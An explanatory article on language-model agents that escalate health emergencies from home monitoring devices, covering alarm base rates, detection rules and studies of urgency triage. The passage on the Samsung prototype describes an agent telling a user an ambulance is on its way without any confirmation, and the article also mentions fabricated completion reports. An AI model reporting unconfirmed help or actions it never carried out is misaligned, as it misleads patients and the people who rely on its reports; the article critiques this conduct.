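# Emergency escalation by language-model agents in remote health monitoring: how it should work and where it fails

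## How a health alert travels from a sensor to an ambulance

In remote patient monitoring, patients take health readings at home and someone elsewhere reviews them. The devices are mostly simple, such as a blood pressure cuff, a scale, a glucose monitor, a smartwatch, or a pulse oximeter, the fingertip clip that estimates how much oxygen the blood carries. Some send readings to the clinic automatically, while others require the patient to type them into an app. Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, paid more than $500 million for this monitoring in 2024, according to *Billing for Remote Patient Monitoring in Medicare*, a review by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG). Nearly one million Medicare patients received it that year, 27% more than in 2023, according to *OIG report identifies remote patient monitoring billing compliance concerns*, the law firm McDonald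 Hopkins' summary of that review.

These services mostly suit problems that develop slowly. For example, a nurse notices that a patient's weight or blood pressure is gradually rising, and phones to change a dose or book a visit. *How can I use remote patient monitoring?*, a patient guide from the US health department (HHS), warns that "RPM devices are not emergency tools" and advises anyone who suspects an emergency to call 911. It also suggests asking the clinic whom to contact after office hours. This advice doesn't help a patient who has a dangerous reading at night but is asleep, confused or too breathless to phone. Some developers want to help such patients with software built on language models, which would assess the reading and then start contacting people. Escalation means passing a case to someone who can act on it, whether a relative, a clinician or the emergency services.

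### One reading at 02:10

A hypothetical 74-year-old patient lives alone and has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease that makes breathing difficult. The patient wears a pulse oximeter at night, and at 02:10 it measures a blood oxygen saturation of 84%.

Most healthy people have an oxygen saturation between 95% and 100%, and people with lung disease can have lower levels, according to *Pulse Oximeter Basics*, a consumer guide from the FDA, the US regulator of drugs and medical devices. How much lower depends on the person. *Quality statement 3* from NICE, which writes clinical guidance for England, covers COPD patients whose saturation stays at 92% or less at rest even when their disease is stable. A reading of 84% is low even for these patients. NICE's *Quality statement 6* gives a target of 88% to 92% for patients who need emergency oxygen during a flare-up.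 The target has an upper limit because uncontrolled oxygen can weaken some patients' breathing and let carbon dioxide build up in their blood, so it would be bad advice for an agent to suggest turning up the oxygen to be safe.

So the number is worrying, but it does not prove an emergency. It leaves a good deal open:

- Whether the clip has slipped. Cold fingers, movement, poor circulation, nail polish and skin pigmentation can also throw the estimate off.
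- What is normal for this patient at this hour.
- Whether the level has been sinking all night or dipped for a few seconds.
- How the patient feels. Some people with low oxygen have few symptoms or none, so even "I'm fine" would not settle the matter.
- Whether the patient uses oxygen at home, and whether the tube has come off.
- Whether the patient is awake, can reach a phone and can open the front door.

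Software may be able to fetch some of these answers from a health record or earlier readings. For the others, somebody has to ask the patient or go and look.

### Agents and tool calls

An agent is a language model that can take actions through software tools as well as produce text. Vatsal, Dubey and Singh (2026) use a similar definition in *Agentic AI in Healthcare & Medicine*, their review of 49 studies. They require the model to drive the planning and decisions, and they exclude systems that run purely on hand-written rules.

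The model reaches the outside world by means of tool calls. A tool call is a structured request to run a function, such as reading a record or placing a phone call. Here is an invented one for the 02:10 reading:

```
Request:
{"tool": "get_latest_reading",
 "arguments": {"patient_id": "P-074", "measure": "blood_oxygen"}}

Returned result:
{"value_percent": 84, "time": "02:10", "signal_quality": null}
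```

The model writes the request, with arguments that specify the patient and the measurement. Fixed code, which is ordinary rule-based software outside the model, runs the function and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes another request or a final answer. In this example, the empty signal-quality field matters as much as the 84, because the result does not rule out a loose clip.

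The agent contacts a relative or an ambulance the same way, with a phone number and a message as the arguments. If a messaging function returns "true", that normally means only that the message was sent. The agent needs separate evidence that anyone read it.

### The seven steps

Between the first abnormal reading and the arrival of help, the case has to pass through seven steps.

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who or what does it |
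|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Sensor readings | An alert that something is out of range or changing | The device and fixed code |
| 2. Judge urgency | The alert, earlier readings, the health record | A level, such as "emergency" or "review tomorrow" | The agent or a clinician |
| 3. Choose an action | The urgency level, the care plan, the limits of the agent's authority | A decision to wait, ask or escalate, and to whom | The agent within set limits, or a clinician |
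| 4. Check with the user | A question by phone, speaker or app | An answer, a cancellation or silence | The agent asks and the patient answers |
| 5. Locate | The address on file, the phone's position | A place that a crew can find and enter | Fixed code, at the agent's request |
| 6. Contact | A recipient, a message, the location | A delivered message or an open phone line | The agent, through tool calls, or a member of staff |
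| 7. Confirm that someone has taken over | The recipient's reply | A named person who has the case, or a reason to try someone else | The recipient replies and fixed code keeps the time |

For the 74-year-old, a good run might start with fixed code detecting that 84% is below the limit set for this patient and starting the agent. The agent fetches the night's earlier readings and the medication list, rates the case as a likely emergency, and decides to ask the patient first. While waiting for a reply, it looks up the address, because step 5 can begin before step 4 finishes. When nobody answers, it alerts a relative and either the monitoring service's night staff or the emergency call centre, the office that answers an emergency number and sends an ambulance. If the relative's phone is off, the agent returns to step 6 with another contact. Throughout, human staff should be available as a fallback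 to take over when the agent is unsure, fails or reaches the limit of its authority.

The last step, which is easy to leave out, is an acknowledgement from the receiver that the alert arrived and that a named person has taken it on. Neither a delivery receipt nor a voicemail greeting shows that someone has taken on the alert.

*Multi Agent based Medical Assistant for Edge Devices* (Gawade, Akhouri and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype from Samsung's research institute in Bangalore that divides the work between two fine-tuned versions of a small language model. The planner writes the next action and the reason for it, and the caller turns that action into a tool call. When the user presses an SOS button, the assistant calls `get_location` for the coordinates, `search_ambulance` for the nearest ambulance and its phone number, and `send_message` twice, once to the ambulance and once to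 the user's emergency contacts. It then notifies the user that the ambulance "has been informed and is on its way."

Nothing in the sequence supports the second half of that sentence. The text to the ambulance returned "true", which the tool's description defines as a message successfully sent, but no one had replied. The function that notifies the user is even less informative because, according to its description, it always returns "true".

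This message comes from a set of synthetic examples that Gawade and colleagues generated with another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to train and test the assistant, so no patient received it. But a model trained on such examples learns to announce an ambulance that nobody has confirmed. The prototype scored 100% on its SOS cases, which Gawade and colleagues attribute to the fixed sequence of actions. The scoring compared the model's output with reference examples, so the prototype could get a perfect score even if the seventh step was missing.

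A related but more obvious error is fabricated completion, where an agent reports an action that no tool call carried out. The Samsung example differs because the text message was sent.

### Advising, sorting and contacting

The phrase "health agent" covers three kinds of system, and evidence about one says little about the others.

An advising chatbot responds only when someone types to it, so it does nothing at 02:10 while the patient is asleep. When someone does ask, it may judge urgency well and tell the user to call an ambulance, but the user has to make the call. Many such chatbots have no tools and so are not agents in the sense above.

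A sorting agent helps clinicians by reading incoming alerts, looking up each patient's history and ranking cases by how soon they need care, which hospitals call triage. Its errors appear on a nurse's or doctor's screen, where a person may still notice them if someone is watching at the time. One example is Sentinel, which *From Days to Minutes* (Kim, Kung and colleagues, 2026) tested on past home readings.

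A contacting agent reaches people itself, so it also has to get steps 4 to 7 right. Designs differ in how much they leave to the agent. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) built SuperSenseDoctor, a home-sensing prototype that can prompt the resident or notify family but needs a human's confirmation to use its emergency channel.

One product can also belong to different kinds depending on what triggers it. The Samsung assistant contacts an ambulance when the user presses the button, but when it detects abnormal vital signs, it alerts only the user. In one of the synthetic examples, the oxygen reading is 85%, one point above the running case, and the heart rate is 41. The assistant notifies the user of the numbers, suggests contacting emergency services or booking an appointment "if you are feeling unwell", and then records the process as successfully completed. If the 74-year-old had this assistant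 and did not wake up, nobody else would be alerted.

Most published evidence concerns the advising and sorting kinds. The broadest count comes from Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2026), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, who reviewed 93 systems for remote monitoring and home care, many of them running on rules or older machine learning with no language model involved. They graded each system by how closely its decisions connect to actions:

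| What the system does | Systems (of 93) | In sustained real-world use |
|---|---|---|
| Senses, predicts or relays data only | 4 | 0 |
| Analyses, alerts or recommends, while humans keep authority over care | 67 | 4 |
| Proposes, prepares or triggers an action under human authorisation or supervision | 14 | 0 |
| Acts without immediate human confirmation, within set rules | 8 | 0 |

The grades do not exactly match the three kinds. A system that texts a caregiver can fall in the second row, since the caregiver decides what to do, and the "actions" in the lower rows include a robot moving around a house as well as calls for help. Even so, all four systems in sustained use leave the action to people, and none of the 22 that go further has got past a pilot. Ragusa and colleagues suggest that the cautious systems mature more easily because a human still makes the final decision, but they note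 that their data cannot establish the cause.

The review by Vatsal and colleagues, which covers language-model agents specifically, has similar findings. The agents in its 49 studies were best at giving advice based on retrieved information. About 92% could not be activated by an event, such as a new reading. Event activation is a basic requirement for the 02:10 case, because the patient is not going to open an app and ask. The review's search ended in June 2025, and newer systems such as SuperSenseDoctor do start from sensor events, so the 92% figure describes an earlier stage of the field.

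### Missed and unnecessary escalation

An agent can fail the patient by not escalating a case that needs it (a missed escalation) or by alerting a relative, a clinician or an ambulance crew when there is no need (an unnecessary escalation). Setting the alarm to trigger sooner, for example when blood oxygen falls below 90% instead of 85%, generally reduces missed escalations but increases unnecessary ones.

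Three measures describe how well a system separates emergencies from everything else. Suppose that a monitoring service handles 1,000 alerts, of which 20 turn out to be true emergencies (all these figures are invented):

| | True emergency | Not an emergency | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System flags it | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| System does not flag it | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true emergencies that the system flags, here 18 out of 20, or 90%. Specificity is the share of non-emergencies that it leaves unflagged, here 882 out of 980, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true emergencies, here 18 out of 116, or about 16%.

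Studies often decide which cases are true emergencies by having clinicians review the same cases and using their judgment as the reference. When a system sorts cases into several levels of urgency, undertriage means rating a case as less urgent than the reference judgment, and overtriage means rating it as more urgent. Both terms describe only the rating, not what anyone did in response.

Sensitivity has the same limit, because it measures performance at step 2 but not at steps 5, 6 and 7. If the messages about three of the 18 flagged emergencies went to an old phone number and nobody followed up, sensitivity would still be 90%, because the system flagged them. But the number of patients with a missed escalation would rise from two to five out of 20.

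The positive predictive value is low for a different reason, which is that non-emergencies outnumber emergencies by 49 to 1. The system in the table correctly classifies 90% of emergencies and 90% of non-emergencies, but it still raises more than five false alarms for every true one.

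## Detecting a possible emergency without flooding people with alarms

The 1,000 alerts in that example had already passed an earlier test, because no monitoring service investigates every reading it receives. A pulse oximeter that reports once a minute sends 1,440 readings a day, and on most days all of them are harmless. Step 1 has to reduce these readings to a few events that deserve attention. True emergencies are far rarer among the raw readings than among those alerts, where they were 1 in 50.

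### The base-rate problem

Suppose that one reading in 10,000 comes from a true emergency, and that a detector has 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity. For every 10,000 readings:

```
True alerts:         1 × 0.95       =   0.95
False alerts:        9,999 × 0.01   =  99.99
Share that is real:  0.95 / 100.94  =   0.94%
```

Only about 1 alert in 100 is real. One patient produces 10,000 readings in about a week, which means 14 false alarms a day. A nurse watching 50 such patients would get around 700 a day.

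Raising specificity would help far more than raising sensitivity. If specificity rose from 99% to 99.99%, there would be only one false alert per 10,000 readings, and nearly half of all alerts would be real. If the detector instead caught every emergency, the share of real alerts would rise only from 0.94% to 0.99%.

Even a highly specific detector can raise more false alarms than true ones. In *A smartphone-based online system for fall detection with alert notifications* (2021), 23 people at high risk of falling carried phones for a total of 2,070 days, during which the software classified 14.9 million movement events. It detected 27 of 37 falls and raised one false alarm every 46 days. Its specificity was above 99.9%, but only 37.5% of its alarms were for falls, and many of the rest were for stumbles.

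Monitoring sick patients produces far more alerts. In *Randomized Controlled Trial to Assess the Feasibility of a Novel Clinical Decision* (2024), Alcoceba-Herrero, Coco-Martín and colleagues gave smartwatches and pulse oximeters to patients isolating at home with COVID-19 in Spain in the winter of 2021–22. The devices raised 60,618 alerts. Software closed about 95% of them without involving staff, because the measurement was faulty or because the patient answered a question in the app, for example by confirming that they were exercising. Of the rest, 405 were severe. Five of those went to the emergency service, which phoned the patients and decided that none needed further care.

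Alcoceba-Herrero and colleagues report no unnecessary escalations to the emergency service, but all five calls turned out to be unneeded. The trial also can't show whether the filters would have let a true emergency through, because nobody who completed it developed pneumonia or was hospitalized.

### How a reading becomes an event

The simplest rule is a fixed threshold. The Spanish trial treated any blood oxygen reading below 92% as severe, which may suit people whose lungs are normally healthy but is a poor fit for COPD. In *Wearable Finger Pulse Oximetry for Continuous Oxygen Saturation Measurements* (Buekers, Theunis and colleagues, 2019), 20 patients with stable COPD wore an oximeter at home for a week. Their average at night was 89.9%, so an alarm set at 92% would have sounded for much of the night in a typical patient. Individual night-time averages ranged from 80.3% to 94.3%, so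 a reading of 84% would have been better than usual for the patient with the lowest average.

A personal baseline deals with this by comparing each patient with their own normal values. *Hospital Is Not the Home* (2024) recommends this approach for home monitoring and illustrates it with 28 hospital patients receiving CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that can cause a dangerous immune reaction with fever. An alarm set two standard deviations above each patient's usual temperature detected the problem a median of 184 minutes earlier than standard nursing care, while a fixed temperature threshold detected it only 22 minutes earlier.

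Personalized alarm thresholds can increase the number of alarms. *Discrepancies between Promised and Actual AI Capabilities* (2024), a review of hospital monitoring, describes a simulation on 39 surgical patients in which the best combination of adjusted thresholds raised early sensitivity from 39% to 61% and alarms from 0.49 to 0.59 per patient per day. That seems a good trade.

If the software keeps updating the baseline while a patient slowly gets worse over a week, it will come to treat the decline as normal. A fixed lower limit alongside the baseline guards against that. The software also has to compare readings taken under similar conditions, because the patients in the Dutch study had lower oxygen at night than when resting during the day, and their resting level varied by an average of 10.8 percentage points within a single day.

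A persistence rule requires the abnormal value to last. Sigvardt, Mølgaard and colleagues (2026), in *Alert burden when monitoring patients' vital signs continuously at home*, applied such rules to recordings from 98 patients who had just left a Copenhagen hospital, 52% of whom had COPD. The lower the oxygen, the sooner the alert:

| Blood oxygen at or below | Time before an alert |
|---|---|
| 92% | 60 minutes |
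| 88% | 10 minutes |
| 85% | 5 minutes |
| 80% | 1 minute |

Without any filtering, the median patient generated 74 alerts a day across all vital signs. Removing faulty signals reduced this to 67, and adding rules on severity and duration reduced it to 5. So most of the alerts came from deviations too mild or too brief to meet the rules, rather than from signals the software could recognise as faulty.

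The rules can also remove warnings that matter. Three patients had a serious medical event during monitoring or within a day of it. In the 24 hours beforehand, the unfiltered system would have raised 17, 22 and 34 alerts for them. Filtering would have reduced these to 0, 3 and 8, leaving one patient with no warning. Three events are far too few to estimate a miss rate, and Sigvardt and colleagues draw no conclusion about safety.

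Requiring several abnormal readings in a row before raising an alarm removes momentary glitches much better than lasting faults, because false readings are not independent. A sensor clip that has slipped at 02:10 will probably still be loose at 02:11. A detector with 99% specificity will therefore produce three false readings in a row more often than the once in a million tries expected if readings were independent. Under that same assumption, requiring three in a row would also lower sensitivity from 95% to about 86%.

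The system still needs to check the sensor directly. In *Assessment of Remote Vital Sign Monitoring and Alarms*, Zahradka, Geoghan and colleagues (2022) describe an armband made by their employer, Current Health. Besides pulse, breathing and oxygen, it estimates how much the wearer is moving, how well blood flows under the sensor and whether the band is on the arm. The software can then exclude readings taken while the wearer was moving heavily or wearing the band incorrectly.

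They also simulated different alarm settings on recordings from 76 patients receiving hospital-level care at home. The same recordings produced from 65 to 3,113 alarms, depending on the rules and how often the software checked the readings. Rules that considered one vital sign at a time raised the most alarms, while those that mostly required several signs to be abnormal together raised the fewest. The simulation counted alarms without checking them against what happened to the patients, so it shows how much the settings affect the number of alarms but not which settings are best.

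### Waking the language model only for events

All of these rules can run in fixed code, so some newer designs use it to screen every reading and start the language model only when a rule is triggered.

SuperSenseDoctor, the prototype by Zhang and colleagues, works this way. It uses WiFi signals, a radar and a heat sensor to follow breathing, heartbeat, movement, falls and skin temperature without touching the resident. It doesn't measure blood oxygen, so for the 74-year-old it could supply a breathing rate but not the 84%. Its software goes through four stages:

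1. Every second, each sensor supplies a value, a confidence score, a quality flag and a record of where the value came from.
2. The software arbitrates between the WiFi and radar estimates. If both are reliable and agree, it averages them, giving more weight to the more confident one. If only one is reliable, it relies on that one. If both are plausible but conflict, it keeps both values and records the conflict as an event.
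3. A rule-based screen compares the result with thresholds, the resident's baseline, persistence rules and the quality flags. Normal results go into the history without any use of the language model. High-risk combinations skip the model and take a direct "reflex" path.
4. The language model receives the remaining events. It looks up the baseline, sensor quality and recent history, then assigns a level from L0 to L4.

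At L0 and L1, the system continues observing. At L2 it asks the resident a question, at L3 it messages the family, and at L4 it uses the emergency channel, which needs a human's confirmation. Zhang and colleagues call the screen in stage 3 the "Nurse Agent", although it contains no language model.

Speed is one reason for the split. In 95% of runs, the screen took no more than 0.56 milliseconds and the path through the model, GPT-5.4, no more than about 6.6 seconds. The model is too slow to keep up with a new set of readings every second, but it only has to handle those the screen flags. Its delay is also small next to a persistence rule that waits five minutes. The drawback is that the model never receives an emergency that the rules fail to flag, so the whole system can be no more sensitive than the fixed code.

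The prototype did well on its tests. The screen produced the expected events in 58 of 60 cases, the arbitration was right in 23 of 24 conflicts between sensors, and the model chose the expected level and channel in 22 of 24 scenarios. But these were small sets of constructed cases with no patients, and 22 of 24 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 74% to 98%. Zhang and colleagues also do not report whether the two wrong answers were too cautious or not cautious enough, which matters most for an emergency system.

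The 60 screening cases provide even less information about false alarms, because the test deliberately concentrated on falls, conflicts and borderline values, whereas the screen examines 86,400 states a day, nearly all normal. The tests of vital-sign accuracy did use real sensor recordings, but only about 45 minutes in total.

*VitalAgent* (Zhu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) has a similar structure and a more realistic test. The researchers tested whether it could detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that often comes and goes, in 90.2 hours of existing heart recordings from 69 people. The recordings contained 47 episodes. Atrial fibrillation isn't usually an emergency in itself, but detecting it poses the same problem of finding rare episodes in a long signal.

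The software divides the signal into 10-second windows. A neural network called ECGFounder, which is not a language model, checks each one, and the system sends an alert only after three consecutive windows support the diagnosis. The network wrongly flagged about 13% of the normal windows, but the system sent alerts in only 0.06% of them. The three-window rule, a stricter score for confirmation and the suppression of repeated alerts all contributed to this reduction.

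Zhu and colleagues compared four versions, one of which added a language model to judge how urgent each event was:

| Version | Episodes confirmed (of 47) | Episodes with a new alert (of 47) | False alerts per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules based on the time between heartbeats | 31 | 24 | 4.1 |
| ECGFounder | 33 | 12 | 0.2 |
| ECGFounder and the rules | 35 | 12 | 3.4 |
| ECGFounder, the rules and the language model | 35 | 15 | 3.9 |

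With ECGFounder alone, 35 of the 47 episodes got no new alert, but 21 of those came while an earlier alert for the same person was still open, so the software treated them as a continuation. The other 14 never met the three-window requirement, 11 of them because they were too short.

The language model brought three more episodes to attention but added about 40 false alerts over the whole test. Zhu and colleagues conclude that it provided no clear net benefit. This is partly because they let the model raise the urgency of an event, which sometimes triggered another alert, but did not let it cancel an alert from the fixed code. This limit prevents the model from silencing a real warning, but it also means the model can only add alarms. A version that could cancel alerts might reduce false ones, but it would need much stronger evidence that it doesn't cancel real ones.

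Neither test measured whether a language model separates emergencies from harmless events better than fixed rules do. Kim and colleagues' comparison of Sentinel with threshold rules comes closer, but it is more about judging urgency than detecting emergencies.

### Automatic emergency calls without a language model

Consumer devices already call emergency services automatically, and their record shows how demanding the false-alarm problem becomes at scale. The best-documented example is the feature on Google's Pixel Watch that detects a loss of pulse, a sign of cardiac arrest. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, describe three checks that all have to agree:

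1. The pulse signal drops suddenly while the arm is still.
2. A machine-learning model estimates how likely it is that the pulse has really stopped.
3. The watch uses additional lights and sensors to search for a weak pulse.

The watch then prompts the wearer twice and calls for help if the wearer doesn't respond for 35 seconds. In one study the prompts appeared 16 times, and responsive wearers cleared 15 of them, preventing many mistaken calls.

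In *Automated loss of pulse detection on a commercial smartwatch*, Shah, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated the loss of pulse in cardiac arrest by cutting off blood flow to the arm. The watch detected 67% of these simulated events, and in everyday use it made one unintended emergency call per 21.67 user-years. Missing about a third of events to keep false calls this rare may be sensible for unwitnessed cardiac arrest, since usually nobody would otherwise call for help.

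Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the instructions for the feature, gives worse figures of 64.5% sensitivity and one false call per 7.75 user-years. Each of the two false-call rates is based on a single mistaken call, so they conflict less than they appear to. The difference still matters for emergency services, because among a million users the first rate implies about 46,000 unintended calls a year and the second about 129,000. Jake Sunshine, one of the Google researchers, reported in UniSR's *Loss of Pulse* (2026) that the false-positive rate since launch had been lower than in the earlier research, but he gave no number.

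These results also don't apply to the patients that remote monitoring mostly serves. Google excludes people with coronary artery disease from the feature's intended users and has not tested it on people with cognitive impairment or reduced blood flow to the wrist.

A detector can also fail when people use it in places its designers did not plan for. Apple added car-crash detection to the iPhone 14 in September 2022, and that winter the phones began reporting skiers who had fallen. KUNC's *Colorado ski town emergency dispatch centers fielding dozens of automated 911 calls* (2023) reported that one Colorado emergency call centre was getting 15 to 20 automated calls a day from four ski areas. The director of another centre complained of "diverting essential resources away from people who need it." Fox Business' *Apple crash detection software triggers fake 911 calls* reported that a centre in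 Minnesota had counted 155 false calls since the start of December. In Nagano, Japan, emergency services received 134 false calls in just over five weeks, mainly from the same feature, according to Digital Trends.

These figures are historical and come from places where false calls were unusually common, so they don't show how today's phones perform. But they do show how much the base rate depends on the setting. A violent jolt is much more likely to mean a crash on a motorway than on a ski slope.

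### A slipped sensor or falling oxygen?

The first step for the 74-year-old is to check whether the 84% reading is real. False low readings on a sleeping patient are uncommon but not negligible. Buekers and colleagues found that 99.3% of their night-time data was valid, compared with 68% during moderate or vigorous activity. The oximeter marked most of the invalid night-time data with an error code, but another 0.24% of the night-time data, or about 70 seconds in an eight-hour night, looked like ordinary readings and had to be removed afterwards. A rule that reacts to a single reading could raise a false alarm because of one of these.

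The false values tended to be sudden low numbers next to error codes, so the minutes around 02:10 are more informative than the reading itself. Several other measurements help too, if the patient's devices supply them:

| Evidence | Suggests a slipped clip | Suggests falling oxygen |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier readings | Normal until a sudden drop, with error codes or gaps nearby | A decline over many minutes, with few gaps |
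| Signal strength | Weak or erratic | Steady |
| Movement | The patient moved just before the drop | The patient was lying still |
| Pulse rate | The clip disagrees with a second sensor | The clip and the second sensor agree |
| Breathing rate | Usual for this patient | Faster or slower than usual |
| After someone refits the clip | The reading returns to its usual level | The reading stays low |

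No single row is enough to identify the cause. Someone who is short of breath may move about and dislodge the clip, in which case both explanations are true. A poor signal should therefore count as a separate problem, as a conflict between sensors does in SuperSenseDoctor, and should not cancel the alert.

Gaps in the data need similar care. VitalAgent sensibly does not treat missing data as a sign of recovery, but a gap resets its count of consecutive abnormal windows. If an oximeter followed the same rule, a clip that kept losing contact could repeatedly reset the count while the patient's oxygen fell. A separate limit on how long the signal can be unreliable would catch this.

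The waiting time should depend on how quickly the condition does harm. In cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation, according to Shah and Sunshine, so a five-minute wait would be too long. Under the Copenhagen rules, the wait for an oxygen level of 84% is five minutes. If the level first fell below 85% at 02:10 and stayed there, the alert would come at 02:15.

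By then, fixed code could have gathered most of the evidence in the table and passed it to the language model as a single event. An invented example:

```
{"event": "low_blood_oxygen",
 "time": "02:15",
 "value_percent": 84,
 "minutes_at_or_below_85": 5,
 "usual_at_night_percent": 90,
 "change": "down 6 points since 00:40",
 "breaths_per_minute": 26,
 "usual_breaths_per_minute": 18,
 "signal_quality": "unknown"}
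```

The steady decline and the faster breathing make a slipped clip unlikely here, though the signal quality is still unknown.

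## How well language models judge urgency

At 02:15 the fixed code passes its event to the language model, which has to decide how urgent the event is. Researchers test this judgment by giving a model past readings from real patients, or vignettes, which are short written descriptions of invented cases. The share of emergencies that models recognised ranges from about half to 23 of 24, and much of the difference comes from which cases the researchers chose and how the model had to answer.

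### Sentinel's test on real readings

The study closest to the 02:10 case is Kim and colleagues' test of Sentinel, an agent from AnsibleHealth, a US company that monitors people with chronic diseases. Sentinel runs on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and has 21 tools, most of which fetch parts of the health record, such as diagnoses, medication, earlier readings and clinical notes. It made about 10 tool calls per reading, with more for readings it rated as emergencies (14) than for those it rated as harmless (9). It then chose one of four levels:

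| Level | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Emergency | Clinical staff contact the patient within 60 minutes |
| Urgent | Clinical staff contact the patient within 24 hours |
| Monitor | Someone reviews the reading within 14 days |
| Not an issue | Nothing |

So "emergency" here means a prompt phone call, which is a lower bar than sending an ambulance.

Kim and colleagues ran Sentinel on 500 readings that 340 patients sent in on one weekday in 2026. The patients' average age was 70, about a quarter had COPD, and 195 of the readings came from pulse oximeters. Six clinicians (three physicians and three nurse practitioners) rated the readings without seeing Sentinel's answers. Three of the six rated each reading, and their majority vote became the reference. All three chose different levels for 33 readings, which left 467 for the comparison.

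The study also tested two sets of rules without a language model. One used fixed thresholds, such as 88% blood oxygen for COPD patients. The other used a personal baseline, checking for unusual changes from each patient's previous 30 days.

| | Sentinel | Fixed thresholds | Personal baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies rated as emergencies (of 24) | 23 | 0 | 2 |
| Emergency and urgent cases flagged as either (of 104) | 92 (88.5%) | 102 (98.1%) | 19 (18.3%) |
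| False alerts among the other 363 readings | 52 | 148 | 22 |

Sentinel caught 23 of 24 emergencies, a sensitivity of 95.8%, but the sample is small. The 95% confidence interval (Wilson method) runs from about 80%, or one missed emergency in five, to about 99%.

It also rated 33 other readings as emergencies, so only 23 of its 56 emergency ratings (41%) matched the clinicians' vote. Emergencies made up 5% of these readings. If they made up 2%, as in the earlier example of 1,000 alerts, the same error rates would lower that share to about 21%. That may be acceptable if an emergency rating leads to a phone call from a nurse, but it would be hard to defend for an agent that sends ambulances.

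The fixed thresholds missed 2 of the 104 emergency and urgent cases, while Sentinel missed 12, at least 11 of which were urgent cases rather than emergencies. But Sentinel raised 96 fewer false alerts. Whether that is worth missing ten more cases depends on how many alerts the staff can handle.

The thresholds scored zero in the first row because they had no way to rate a reading above "urgent", the rating they gave all 24 emergencies. The guideline limits stopped at "urgent". The points score required seven points for "emergency", but the two vital signs in a single reading could supply at most six. For the 74-year-old, these rules would have flagged the 84% reading but allowed staff 24 hours to respond.

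The personal baseline did worst, rating 11 of the 24 emergencies as "not an issue", because it had adapted to long-standing abnormal values.

### How far to trust the Sentinel result

Nobody checked what happened to the patients afterwards, so the reference is only as accurate as the clinicians' votes. All three clinicians agreed on 43% of the readings, and the share that each clinician called an emergency ranged from 0.8% to 16%. Some of Sentinel's 33 false emergencies may therefore have been real, and both the clinicians' vote and Sentinel may have missed others.

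To examine the first possibility, Kim and colleagues had two physicians re-rate the 17 readings that Sentinel had rated at least two levels above the vote. After discussion, the physicians supported Sentinel's level or a higher one in 11 cases and chose a level between Sentinel's and the vote in the other six. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning, which may have swayed them. Kim and colleagues report no similar review of the 38 readings that Sentinel rated below the vote.

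They also compared Sentinel with the individual clinicians, judging each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading. Sentinel recognised 39 of 40 emergencies and the clinicians 24 of 40. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the same reading could count up to three times among the 40. The clinicians also worked quickly from a prepared summary, typically spending between 7 and 28 seconds on a reading, which is a different task from that of a nurse who phones the patient.

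All eleven authors, including the six clinicians who supplied the reference ratings, list AnsibleHealth as an affiliation. Sentinel contacted nobody during the test, so the study provides evidence only about step 2.

A separate experiment tested how consistently Sentinel rates the same reading. Sentinel rated 100 readings five times each and gave 83 of them the same level every time. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.85. For the emergency level alone, kappa was 0.80, but the interval was wide (0.37 to 1.00) because only 18 of the 500 ratings were emergencies. Sentinel's consistency on emergencies, the cases that matter most, is therefore still largely unknown.

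It was also slower on serious cases. The median reading took 94.5 seconds, but two emergencies that Kim and colleagues describe in detail took 156 and 273 seconds.

### ChatGPT Health and its missed emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a chatbot that gives the public health advice, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) collected 960 responses from it between 9 and 11 January and found that it undertriaged about half of the emergencies (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*).

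The study used 30 scenarios, each written in two versions, one with symptoms only and one that added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which differed in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether someone had offered a misleading opinion about the symptoms. The chatbot had to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department). Three physicians set the reference answers.

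In the vignettes with a single correct answer, the chatbot gave 64 responses to emergencies. In 33 of them (52%), it recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. But the 64 responses covered only two scenarios, a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood).

| Emergency responses undertriaged | Symptoms only | With measurements |
|---|---|---|
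| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

Asthma cases accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In an additional test of four textbook emergencies (stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta), none of the chatbot's 128 responses understated the urgency. The 52% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often the chatbot would miss emergencies in general, though it does show a serious weakness with asthma.

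The asthma explanations are relevant to a patient with COPD. The chatbot noted that the asthma patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of failing breathing, but gave this too little weight, partly because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences".

Adding measurements raised accuracy across all the clear cases from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing unnecessary doctor's visits for minor problems, but it did not reduce undertriage in emergencies. The rate was 56% with measurements and 47% without, a difference small enough to be chance. More worryingly, normal laboratory results seemed to affect the response to a patient who described suicidal thoughts, although they had no bearing on the danger. A banner offering crisis support appeared in all 16 responses without the results and in none of the 16 with them. A monitoring agent receives many normal readings alongside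 each abnormal one, so its developers should check whether irrelevant normal values lower its urgency ratings.

Reassurance from friends or relatives also had an effect, but a limited one. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels were acceptable, a misleading opinion such as "My friend said it's nothing serious" raised the share of changed ratings from 3% to 13%. Some of the opinions were false alarms, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the ratings stayed within the acceptable range, and the opinions had no significant effect on undertriage in the clear cases. Still, an oxygen saturation of 84% in a COPD patient could well be borderline. A daughter who tells the agent "it's always like that at night" might be right, but the agent should check earlier readings before it lowers the rating.

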